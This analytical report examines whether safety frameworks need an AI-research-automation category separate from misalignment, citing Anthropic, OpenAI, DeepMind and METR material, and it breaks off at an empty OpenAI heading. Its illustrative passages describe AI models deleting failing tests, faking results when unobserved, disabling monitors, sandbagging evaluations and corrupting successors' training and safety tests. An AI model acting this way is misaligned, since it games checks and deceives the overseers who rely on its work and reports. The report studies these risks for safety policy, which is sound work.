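# Does an AI research automation threshold duplicate the tracking of misalignment risk?

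## AI research automation and misalignment as categories in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which model abilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards it will adopt once a model has them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

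Safety frameworks sort dangers into categories. METR names three as the most common: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which speeds up AI development. Some developers also track misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In METR's table, six of the twelve developers list automated research in some form, three list misalignment or the broader category of loss of control, and only Google DeepMind lists both separately.

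One view holds that automated AI research is dangerous because misaligned models would build their successors. If so, a developer that already looks for misalignment gains nothing from a separate category for automated research. Google DeepMind merged misalignment and automated research into one domain in April 2026, according to an outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

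For each category in a safety framework, a developer has to describe the danger, build tests, run them on every major model and argue that its safeguards suffice. Staff who do this twice for a single danger have less time for the others. But if a developer deletes a category that covered a distinct danger, nobody tests for that danger any more. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought describes a possible example, in which a burst of AI progress would shorten the time available for dealing with every other AI risk, whatever the models' goals. A test for misaligned models would not detect this danger.

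### How a safety framework works

A safety framework starts from a threat model, an account of how a model could lead to severe harm. In a simple example, someone with a science degree wants to make a biological weapon, and a model supplies the expertise they lack to produce the pathogen. Developers differ on how much harm counts as severe. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a framework, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

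The developer uses the path to set a threshold, which is the level of ability at which the path becomes possible. Until 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy such a weapon. Some developers set thresholds in tiers. OpenAI's "High" tier marks a significant increase in an existing danger and requires safeguards before release. Its "Critical" tier marks a new kind of danger and requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. This timing matters for automated research because a model can do AI research inside the company without being released.

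Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability, since a careless test would understate the danger.

A model that reaches a threshold triggers safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Google DeepMind, for instance, bases its requirements on the research organisation RAND's 1-to-5 scale, which grades security by how capable an attacker a developer can keep out. Other safeguards limit what users can get from the model once it is available.

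The last step is to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) uses a safety case for this, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company makes the model generally available only if a governance body reviews and approves the safety case. If the risk is unacceptable, a framework may require the developer to stop. METR finds that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development.

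Automated research fits this scheme less neatly than biological weapons do because the harm could come from several sources. In METR's summary, AI capabilities could grow or spread faster than developers can secure oversight and safeguards, which could lead to harm from a misaligned model, a thief, a reckless company or some other danger that arrives early. Amazon's framework stresses that automated research could speed up the development of models that help with weapons and hacking. Meta sets no threshold for automated research but tells its evaluators to account for it when they assess other dangers. A developer can therefore take automated research seriously without giving it a category, but it then depends on its other categories to cover any dangers the research leads to.

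### What it means to automate AI research

AI research includes work on both safety and capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. The paper defines "automation" as any use of AI to carry out parts of that process, from a program that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI researchers that do everything. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's role in each from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy).

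At level 1, a researcher occasionally uses the AI for convenience, such as to polish a write-up. At level 2, the AI speeds up part of a task that the human still drives, such as plotting the results of several training runs to reveal a pattern. At level 3, the human and the AI collaborate. A researcher describes an experiment, and a coding agent, a program that can edit files and run commands by itself, writes the code, runs it and fixes what breaks. The human reviews each output and assigns the next task, as *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes for mathematics and machine learning.

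At level 4 the AI carries a general request most of the way to completion while a human supervises and approves. For example, a researcher could hand over a job described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which is to use the code and data behind a published paper to rerun everything and confirm the results. At level 5 the system finds a problem, devises, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use without needing a human. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a small forerunner of this, a pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. Anthropic applies Epoch AI's scale to its own research and reported in September 2026 that none of the work it had measured was at level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

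The step to the top level is larger than the numbering suggests, because it changes who chooses the goal. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model, separates the two highest levels of its own scale in the same way. At the second-highest level, the AI works independently towards objectives that people set, and at the highest it also identifies the objectives. Nine of the model's developers rated eleven kinds of task on that scale, giving ratings from level 2 to level 4. They concluded that autonomy belongs to particular tasks and not to a workflow as a whole.

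Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, categorise automation differently, by whether people have handed over the execution of the work, the review of it, or the decisions about what to pursue and approve. A system that truly replaces a research team has taken over all three. They contrast such an automated researcher, which could shape how the company trains and tests its next model, with an agent assigned to optimise kernels, the low-level code that runs on AI chips, which can affect only how efficiently models run. A model is an earlier model's successor if the earlier model helped to carry out its training, data or testing. Most of the dispute about automated research concerns what passes from a model to its successor.

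An automation threshold is a point on this range at which safeguards apply. Developers have chosen very different points, from a capable engineering assistant for every researcher to the full work of a research team. Some thresholds refer to the pace of progress instead of the share of the work that AI does, and the two do not always rise in proportion. Pistillo and colleagues cite Amdahl's law here, a result from computing about processes that are only partly sped up. If AI takes over a share *p* of the time a project used to need, and does that work almost instantly, the project runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed. Automating 90 per cent makes the project ten times as fast, and 95 per cent twenty times, so the last few human steps limit the speed more than all the earlier ones did. (Real projects also wait for computing power, which this simple form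 of the formula leaves out.) A company could therefore see modest gains from automating most of its research, then very large ones from automating slightly more.

### Misalignment, capability and propensity

Misalignment can be minor. For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent might delete the failing tests, which nobody wanted. An agent that tries and fails to repair the program lacks capability rather than being misaligned.

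Deceptive alignment is harder to deal with, because a misaligned model behaves well during training and testing to keep its own goals. For example, a coding agent that has learned to seek high scores by any route might do honest work when it recognises a test, then go back to faking results when it sees no sign that anyone is checking. Its clean test record would lead its developer to believe, wrongly, that it works honestly.

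To behave like that, a model has to reason instrumentally, which means reasoning about steps, such as avoiding oversight, that would help it reach some further goal. For example, an agent running a long computation might work out that a monitor could halt the job and that disabling the monitor would help. In its February 2025 framework update, Google DeepMind chose to look for a baseline level of this ability as an early sign of deceptive alignment. The levels it sketched combined awareness of the model's own situation with the stealth to get round basic oversight. The ability is not a fault in itself, though, because a well-behaved model would need it to do security work, such as asking how an intruder would evade the logs.

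Evaluators separate capability, what a model is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do. An automation threshold concerns capability. Evaluators set research tasks, push the model to do its best and record how much it completes. The result does not show how the model would use the access that a research job brings. Tracking misalignment takes evidence of both, because a model with bad tendencies is fairly easy to catch if it cannot hide them, and a model that could slip past every monitor does no harm that way if it never tries. OpenAI refers to "ability and propensity" when it describes models that undermine their safeguards. xAI has set a lenient limit on propensity alone. It requires that a model lie less than half the time on a test that compares its answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

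Propensity is much harder to measure than capability. An evaluator can find out whether a model can write a training script by asking for one. To learn what a model tends to do, the evaluator has to observe it in a setting that it does not recognise as a test, and models have become better at recognising tests. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

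Misalignment can also distort capability tests. OpenAI lists "sandbagging" among the behaviours it studies, meaning that a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would under real conditions. A model that sandbagged on research tasks could test below an automation threshold while exceeding it in practice, so a developer that relies on the threshold also relies on some assumption about the model's honesty. The two categories are linked to that extent, but they measure different things. A model might do the work of a whole research team without being misaligned, and a model too weak to help with research might still lie constantly. Any duplication must therefore lie in the danger the categories guard against, not in the tests.

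### Aligned to whom

The danger that automated research would pose with aligned models depends on whom the models are aligned to. Pistillo and colleagues note that the relevant values or interests may be those of humans in general, including the model's developers and the organisations that deploy it. Those interests can conflict. Suppose the head of an AI company orders its automated research system to train the next model with a hidden loyalty to him. A system aligned to its user would comply. One aligned to the developer, meaning the company and not the man who runs it, should check whether the board agrees. One aligned to the law would refuse if the order were illegal and otherwise comply. One aligned to humanity would refuse in any case, but it might also refuse orders that its developer has every right to give, which would look much like misalignment to the developer. Safety frameworks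 tend to favour obedience. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described the danger as misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down, a description that excludes models that never interfere, whatever their operators want from them.

In the dispute over the automation threshold, "residual risk" means the risk from automated AI research that would remain if the models were aligned. Developers otherwise use the phrase for the danger left after safeguards. The size of the residual risk depends on what "aligned" means. If aligned models do what their developer asks, the risk includes concentration of power, in which a few people gain control over others that existing checks can no longer correct. Models aligned to humanity would refuse to help with that, so this part of the risk would shrink. Alignment to humanity would do less to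 reduce the risk from theft, because a thief who has the weights can retrain the model to serve other ends. It also would not, by itself, enable the people in charge to follow research that moves faster than they can read.

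## The argument that the two categories cover the same danger

Nobody appears to have published the full argument for duplication, though several people have come close. Google DeepMind merged its two domains in April 2026, which is what someone who accepted the argument would do. In a template for safety frameworks, METR defines automated AI research as a hazard when it "could outpace safety and alignment measures", so part of the worry is that alignment might fail.

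Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, made a similar argument for dropping the distinction between misalignment and misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. Once someone tells an AI agent to do something harmful by itself, the agent behaves much as a misaligned one would. The technical work overlaps too. For example, looking for a backdoor, a planted input that makes a model change its behaviour, is much like looking for a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm. If overlapping work justifies merging misuse with misalignment, it could also justify merging automated research with misalignment.

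But Ngo's merged category is broader than misalignment. He calls it a "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of humans and AIs that tries to take power illegitimately, whoever leads it. A company head with perfectly obedient models could lead one. A developer that folded automated research into misalignment, as frameworks usually define it, might not look for this danger, though it would if it used Ngo's category instead.

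### The premises

The following version of the argument is a reconstruction, worded to make it as strong as possible.

1. Automated AI research injures nobody directly. It produces models, and any harm comes from what those models do or what people do with them.
2. If people use the new models to build weapons or break into networks, the framework's categories for weapons and hacking already apply.
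3. The only other danger is that the new models pursue goals nobody intended, because misaligned models helped to build them.
4. A developer that tracks misalignment already looks for this.
5. A category that covers no danger of its own costs effort and protects nobody.

Therefore, a framework that tracks misalignment should not have a separate category for automated research.

The argument already assumes that automated research is dangerous, so evidence that such research is arriving quickly, or that it would make misalignment worse, does not count against the argument. By the same reasoning, a city that already inspects electrical wiring should have its inspectors take more care in tall buildings, where fires kill more people, rather than open a separate office for the wiring there.

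A critic of this argument has to find a danger that its premises leave out. Faster research might produce dangerous models before anyone has tested whether they can help with weapons or hacking. Some danger might remain even if every model were aligned. Or a developer that tracks misalignment might still miss the kind that automated research introduces.

### How a misaligned model could corrupt its successor

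The central danger in the argument begins with an ordinary testing failure. For example, a coding agent that seeks high scores by any means could pass its alignment tests, and the developer could then give it part of the work on the next model.

Some of that work involves training data, such as writing practice problems and grading the successor's answers. The agent gives full marks to answers that look right, because its own training rewarded such answers, and the successor learns to produce answers that look right whether or not they are. This can happen without the agent planning it, but a deceptively aligned model could also deliberately choose data that teaches the successor to share its goals.

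The agent also helps to test the successor. If it writes safety tests that reward convincing answers over honest ones, the faulty successor passes. The developer now has a more capable model that has passed its safety tests, so it gives that model more of the next round of work, and its staff read less of what the models produce. After a few rounds, the developer may have no model it can trust to check the others and nobody who understands how the newest one was built. Even if someone notices the problem then, the models that would fix it have the same fault. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) includes this path among the risks of letting AI do AI research on its own.

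Each new model also gives the developer another chance to catch the fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that this chance is 30% each time. The fault would survive five models only about 17% of the time. But if models gradually take over the checking, and the chance falls from 30% to 20%, 10%, 5% and finally zero, the fault would survive about 48% of the time. Much of the danger therefore depends on whether people can still catch a fault after one model has passed it to the next. They might stay able to do so by writing the safety tests themselves, or by having an older model, trained before the fault appeared, do the grading.

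Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes how automated researchers could quickly change the methods of AI development, and how the new methods could make models more likely to develop dangerous goals of their own. Well-behaved models could then build a misaligned successor by mistake. A developer that tested only its current model for misalignment would find nothing, because the misaligned model would not exist yet.

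A defender of the duplication argument can reply that this danger is still misalignment, and that a good misalignment category would require testing every new model. The reply is fair, but it assumes that the developer can test models as fast as automated research produces them. A developer that can't keep up needs warning that research is about to speed up, which testing its current model's goals does not provide.

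### Three tests for duplication

Two categories could duplicate each other by measuring the same things, triggering the same safeguards, or covering the same paths to harm. This report introduces these three tests for duplication, which no framework uses.

The two categories are measured differently, though this does not prove that the dangers differ. A model crosses OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement, its name for automated AI research, by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Neither condition refers to what the model tends to do. According to the post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the outside organisation Apollo evaluated GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, but no outside evaluator checked its capacity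 for self-improvement.

How much the safeguards for the two categories overlap depends on who lists them. Karnofsky suggests three preparations for automated research. The first is a plan for detecting and avoiding misaligned models that seek power, which any misalignment category would also require. The second is protecting model weights from strong espionage programmes. This helps a little with misalignment, since a misaligned model might try to copy its weights out of the company, but its main purpose is to stop human thieves. The third is regulation and international coordination to keep a race for the lead from ending in violent conflict. A developer with a perfect test for misalignment would still need this.

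Anthropic's list fit the duplication argument more closely. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that when a model crossed its first automation threshold, its policy then required the company to identify the most pressing risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. The company would have had to produce the same document under a misalignment category.

The most important test is whether the two categories cover the same paths to harm, because categories can share safeguards and still guard against different dangers. A lock on a laboratory door, for example, helps prevent both theft and the accidental poisoning of children, which are different problems. Setting aside dangers that other categories cover, the duplication argument succeeds if every path from automated research to catastrophe passes through a misaligned model. If some paths do not, the argument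 depends on how likely those paths are.

### A worked example

Suppose AI has taken over most AI research, and there is a 10% chance that the models doing it, or the models they build, are misaligned. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe is 30% if they are misaligned and 2% if they are all aligned. These numbers are invented only to show what the argument depends on.

The misaligned branch contributes 10% × 30%, or 3 percentage points, and the aligned branch contributes 90% × 2%, or 1.8 points. The total risk is 4.8%, and a developer that tracked only misalignment would miss the 37.5% of it that lies in the aligned branch.

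If the 2% were 0.1% instead, the aligned branch would contribute only 0.09 points, or about 3% of the total, and few developers would build a category for that. Nothing about misaligned models differs between the two cases, so the duplication argument is a claim about the aligned branch. Its defenders need to show that little can go wrong when the models are aligned, and describing what misaligned models could do to their successors does not show this.

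The chance of misalignment also affects the answer:

| Chance of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe if misaligned | Chance of catastrophe if aligned | Total risk | Points from aligned branch | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 4.8% | 1.8 | 37.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 0.1% | 3.09% | 0.09 | 3% |
| 1% | 30% | 2% | 2.28% | 1.98 | 87% |
| 50% | 30% | 2% | 16% | 1.0 | 6% |

Someone who expects developers to solve alignment should therefore find the duplication argument less convincing, because most of the remaining danger would be in the aligned branch. Someone who thinks misalignment is as likely as not can say that 94% of the danger comes from the misaligned branch. But the aligned branch, with only 6% of the total in the last row, still carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, a large risk that few other industries would ignore.

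A better defense of the argument is that the 2% may include dangers the framework covers elsewhere. Suppose three-quarters of it comes from terrorists using the new models to make weapons. The category for biological weapons might cover those cases, leaving 0.5% that no other category covers. The aligned branch then contributes 0.45 points out of 3.45, or 13%. The deduction is fair only if developers can run their weapons tests, and act on the results, at the speed of automated research. If a new model arrives every month and a careful test takes three months, the category offers little protection.

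If the models are aligned, the remaining risks are mainly concentration of power, security that lags behind progress, and human overseers who can no longer follow the research. The figure also depends on whom the models are aligned to. It would be higher if AI project leaders built systems that were secretly loyal to them, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns they could.

### Threat models that do not need misalignment

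In April 2025, Josh Clymer of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Clarifying AI R&D threat models*, a post on the dangers of automated AI research, subtitled "(There are a few)". The paper he led with Isabella Duan that month also goes beyond misalignment. Besides the path through successors, it lists theft and society's need for time to adapt to rapid progress. A thief can steal an aligned model as easily as a misaligned one, and a government that takes two years to write a law will take that long whatever the models' goals are. The paper therefore contradicts the premise that misalignment is the only danger left over, though listing these dangers doesn't show that they are likely.

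Karnofsky offers a more systematic way to decide whether a capability deserves a threshold. He calls such thresholds tripwires, because crossing one triggers costly safeguards and, if those are not ready, a delay. He says a good tripwire must be connected to a plausible threat model, meaning that an AI model with the capability, if widely deployed without safeguards, would pose a risk to society beyond those it already faces. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends frameworks for risks with "a credible pathway to extreme harm". CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* applies the idea to testing. It argues that a high score on a set of tasks does not show danger by itself, so evaluators should ask what the model adds to the tools an actor already has.

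Plausibility alone would admit too many capabilities, so Karnofsky adds other conditions. The threat should carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards should be hard to put in place, since a developer can adopt easy ones immediately, without a tripwire. The capability should also be one that could emerge fairly soon and is described clearly enough to guide the design of a demanding test.

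A model crosses Karnofsky's tripwire for automated research if it can do all the work of the main capability research teams at a top AI company for a similar cost, or if it leads by any route to progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024. He estimates that the top teams have no more than a few hundred people each. Because a developer can run many copies of a model, he estimates that crossing the tripwire could be like adding hundreds of thousands of researchers.

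He then lists what could follow:

- AI could become vastly better than people at making weapons, hacking and persuasion, as well as in fields such as robotics, which would create many new risks in quick succession.
- Models could develop dangerous goals of their own as methods change.
- A company or country that was a few months ahead could end up with vastly more capable models than its rivals, which could upset the balance of power and reward whoever took the least care.

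Only the danger from models' goals requires misalignment. Defenders of the argument can assign much of the danger from weapons and hacking to other categories, though the earlier doubt about speed still applies. The danger to the balance of power is harder for them to assign, because no test for biological weapons, hacking or misalignment would show that a developer's own lead had become a threat to everyone else.

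Karnofsky also gives a reason for the tripwire that does not depend on AI speeding up its own development. Developers train their models to be good at AI research, which gives fast feedback and requires little physical work. Models may therefore be able to do AI research before they can do research in fields such as robotics or surveillance. An automation threshold could serve as an early warning for those fields, even if automating AI research never led to a burst of AI progress.

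But Karnofsky's criterion does not settle whether two categories overlap. It compares the world with the capability to the world without it, regardless of whether another tripwire already covers the difference, so two tripwires could both meet it and still guard against the same danger. His own list avoids this problem in the opposite way from the duplication argument, by keeping the research category and placing misalignment under it. None of his six tripwires is for misalignment, and he treats misaligned AI as one of the dangers that automated research brings. He does mention planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as possible further tripwires, and notes that existing tests of long research projects already cover some of these abilities.

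Karnofsky describes his list as a sketch, based on conversations with companies, government institutes and subject experts, and on rough estimates of damage that he did not publish in depth. He calls the dangers from misaligned AI and global power imbalances "speculative and highly debatable". He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He gives reasons to think that the figure for the aligned branch is above zero, but does not estimate how far above.

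### The threshold as a trigger

The main reply to the duplication argument starts from the fact that a developer cannot assume its models are aligned, and it does not depend on the case where the model is aligned. Suppose again that 10% of models are misaligned, and that a misaligned model passes the usual alignment tests 80% of the time while an aligned one always passes. After a clean result, the chance that the model is misaligned falls only from 10% to about 8%, so the developer has learned very little about the model's propensities.

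Uncertainty about whether a model is aligned may not matter if the model is weak. If a misaligned chatbot with no special access has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an 8% chance that it is misaligned adds less than 0.01 percentage points of risk. Once the same developer puts a model in charge of building its successors, the chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe might rise to 30%. The same 8% chance of misalignment then adds about 2.4 points, 300 times as much, even though the evidence for alignment is no worse than before.

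A capability threshold marks this change. A developer trusts its tests of research ability fairly well, so it can use them to decide when to demand more evidence about propensity. It could require that evidence for every model from the start, but a thorough case takes months of expert work, and most models could not do enough damage to justify that work.

Anthropic's policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model did not pose a danger from misalignment once it crossed the automation threshold, although crossing the threshold did not show that the model was misaligned. Two weeks after describing this requirement, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that recommends safeguards for each capability threshold to the whole industry and sets out the company's own plans alongside them. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt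 also discusses misalignment risk in terms of research automation, describing a model's capability by how much it would speed up the work of AI researchers.

One practical problem with this defence is that the trigger can come too late. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement requires a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* takes "several" to mean six, so two and a half years of progress at the old pace would occur before the condition was met (the post rounds this up to three). OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of how long a new generation might take at that speed, so a fault could pass through six generations of successors before this threshold required stronger proof that the first model was sound. OpenAI does have a lower threshold, and would also act if it recognised a superhuman research scientist, though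 the post complains that OpenAI does not say how it would identify one. The post instead proposes stopping development when an independent body judges that a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months.

The other problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. This makes the trigger least reliable for the models it is meant to catch. Developers can reduce the problem by tracking how much their research speeds up, since a model that holds back on tests may still be doing useful work every day. But by the time the speed-up is obvious, the model is already doing the research.

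Even if a developer solved both problems, the reply would justify the threshold only as a trigger for requiring stronger evidence from the developer. It would not show that automated research is a separate danger. A defender of the duplication argument could accept the whole reply and move the threshold into the misalignment category. That would merge the two categories without removing any safeguard against misalignment.

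The merger would still leave the risk from the aligned branch unchanged. In the first worked example, suppose the developer uses the stronger evidence to find half of the misaligned models and shuts them down in time. The misaligned branch then falls from 3 percentage points to 1.5, and the total risk falls from 4.8% to 3.3%. The aligned branch still contributes 1.8 points, which is now more than half of the total.

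## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google divide or join the two risks

Anthropic once required a safety argument about misalignment when a model reached its automation threshold, but it now lists automated research and misalignment as separate risks. OpenAI tracks automated research but has no separate tracked category for misalignment. Google DeepMind covers both risks in one section.

The frameworks are good evidence of the reasons these companies give for their choices, but they cannot show whether those reasons are right. A company might also leave out a category because nobody knows how to measure it, or because the safeguards would be expensive. The wording still matters outside the companies. Safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

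### Anthropic before 2026

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but none for models that could do AI research. The record of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for adding an AI research threshold in October 2024. AI progress might outpace the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks, and the threshold, like Karnofsky's tripwire, could give early warning of models that automate research in other fields. Neither reason depends on the models' goals, although the new risks could include misalignment.

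In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It reached the higher level if it could dramatically speed up effective scaling, the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it.

Two months later, Anthropic's account of the lower level, AI R&D-4, came close to the duplication argument. The company wrote that its security at that stage did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders because the threats behind AI R&D-4 generally did not depend on anyone stealing model weights. They involved AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company on their own. The main document that the threshold triggered, an affirmative case about misalignment, matched this concern. A critic could therefore fairly describe AI R&D-4 as a misalignment category,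 despite its name.

It then became hard to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

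Anthropic found it easier to do the misalignment work for every new frontier model than to decide which models had become good enough at research to need it. This weakens the defence of the threshold as a trigger for that work. If that had been the threshold's only purpose, Anthropic could have deleted it at this point, but the company kept a research threshold in its next policy and attached different safeguards to it.

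### Anthropic's separate rows

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company had amended it four times by July. Its table of dangerous capabilities has two rows on chemical and biological weapons, one on misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one on automated research.

The misalignment row applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they do. Anthropic's concern is irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, it expects this danger mainly inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. Anthropic assigns this path, which the duplication argument relies on, to misalignment, so the research row needs another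 justification.

Anthropic tracks research automation because rapid progress in some fields could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. The research row of its risk table covers AI that can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in such fields, including energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, because current models are probably strongest there and the other fields are harder to assess. It also warns that faster AI research could, by itself, make every other danger in the table develop very quickly.

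A developer whose models reach this threshold should, in Anthropic's view, make a strong argument for each of these claims:

- No user or team, even one that a leading state supports, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the company's products or stealing its model weights.
- Malicious insiders, even those with the most access, get no significant help in causing one. The controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive.
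- Nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, on purpose or by accident, or the models are unlikely for some other reason to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

Only the claim about the models' goals concerns misalignment. For this claim, Anthropic expects developers to use measures similar to those in the misalignment row, "but to a greater degree". The main addition is that Anthropic wants developers to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence, because by this stage the systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might also be good at deception. For example, if one model wrote a safety test and another graded it, developers would need to check the test from the start.

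If Anthropic deleted the research row and moved this stricter standard into the misalignment row, it would keep all its protection against misaligned models but lose the argument about insiders, which no other row requires. The argument about users and thieves would remain only for chemical and biological weapons, whose rows require something similar. The duplication argument assumes that a framework's other categories already cover weapons and hacking, but Anthropic's table has no row for hacking.

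The risks from insiders and from misalignment overlap more than the table suggests. If an executive had a model trained to be secretly loyal to him, the model would have dangerous goals, so the claim about the models' goals would cover it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats such cases as misalignment, since its misalignment chapter includes a claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. A good misalignment category could therefore cover some attempts to seize power. But only the argument about insiders covers an executive who tries to seize power with the help of an ordinary, obedient model that he hasn't retrained.

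Anthropic also reports the two risks separately. Its policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly higher than those of models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically. The August report gave misalignment its own chapter, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate section on automated research.

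Anthropic promises less for itself than it recommends to the industry. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In version 3, Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unless others follow them too. Its own plan for the research row includes ambitious security research and regular tests of its models' alignment. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and models.

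The logs are the part of the plan most relevant to insiders. They might expose an engineer who secretly changed the training data, but they would do less to restrain a chief executive who controls the people reading the alerts. The research row is therefore good evidence that Anthropic considers its own leaders a possible danger, but weaker evidence that anything would stop them.

Another part of the plan overlaps with the biological weapons category. Anthropic aimed to get better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this goal in October 2026. The comparison used the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Shared safeguards therefore don't prove that two categories are duplicates, because automated research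 would then duplicate biological weapons as well as misalignment.

When a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic takes on two further commitments. It must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and leaves out important information. It must also delay development and deployment as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. This requirement lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The misalignment row alone triggers neither commitment, so a company that merged the rows would have to decide which models the commitments applied to.

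### How Anthropic decides that the threshold is met

One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to conclude that its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

The other way depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, and automation must plausibly account for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one, which squares the yearly growth in effective scale. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would grow by about 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, not 18.

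The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration. Faster progress that came from buying more chips or hiring more staff would not count.

Doubling researchers' productivity may not meet this condition, because bottlenecks such as computing power can limit progress. Readers pointed out that the wording of version 3.0 could refer to either productivity or progress, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress.

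In July Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be met if AI doubled the rate of progress but only offset a slowdown from other causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that good ideas were becoming harder to find, so that progress without AI help would have slowed from ninefold to threefold growth a year, while AI research assistants keep it at ninefold. The assistants have doubled the rate of progress, since 3² = 9, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the AI-driven speed-up could keep cancelling out the slowdown, leaving a steady pace. The company wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and it acknowledges that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

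The July decision makes the pace condition a poor substitute for a misalignment category. In the invented example, AI might be doing half the research, with many chances to corrupt its successors, while the pace stayed normal. The research threshold would not be met unless the models could replace the whole research staff. The misalignment row would still apply, because it depends on a model's access and abilities, not the company's pace.

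The word "expect" further separates the two risks. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 based on future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than its observations of current models. A developer can forecast the pace of its research but cannot test the goals of a model it has not built, so there would have been nothing to examine in a misalignment assessment.

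### OpenAI's self-improvement category

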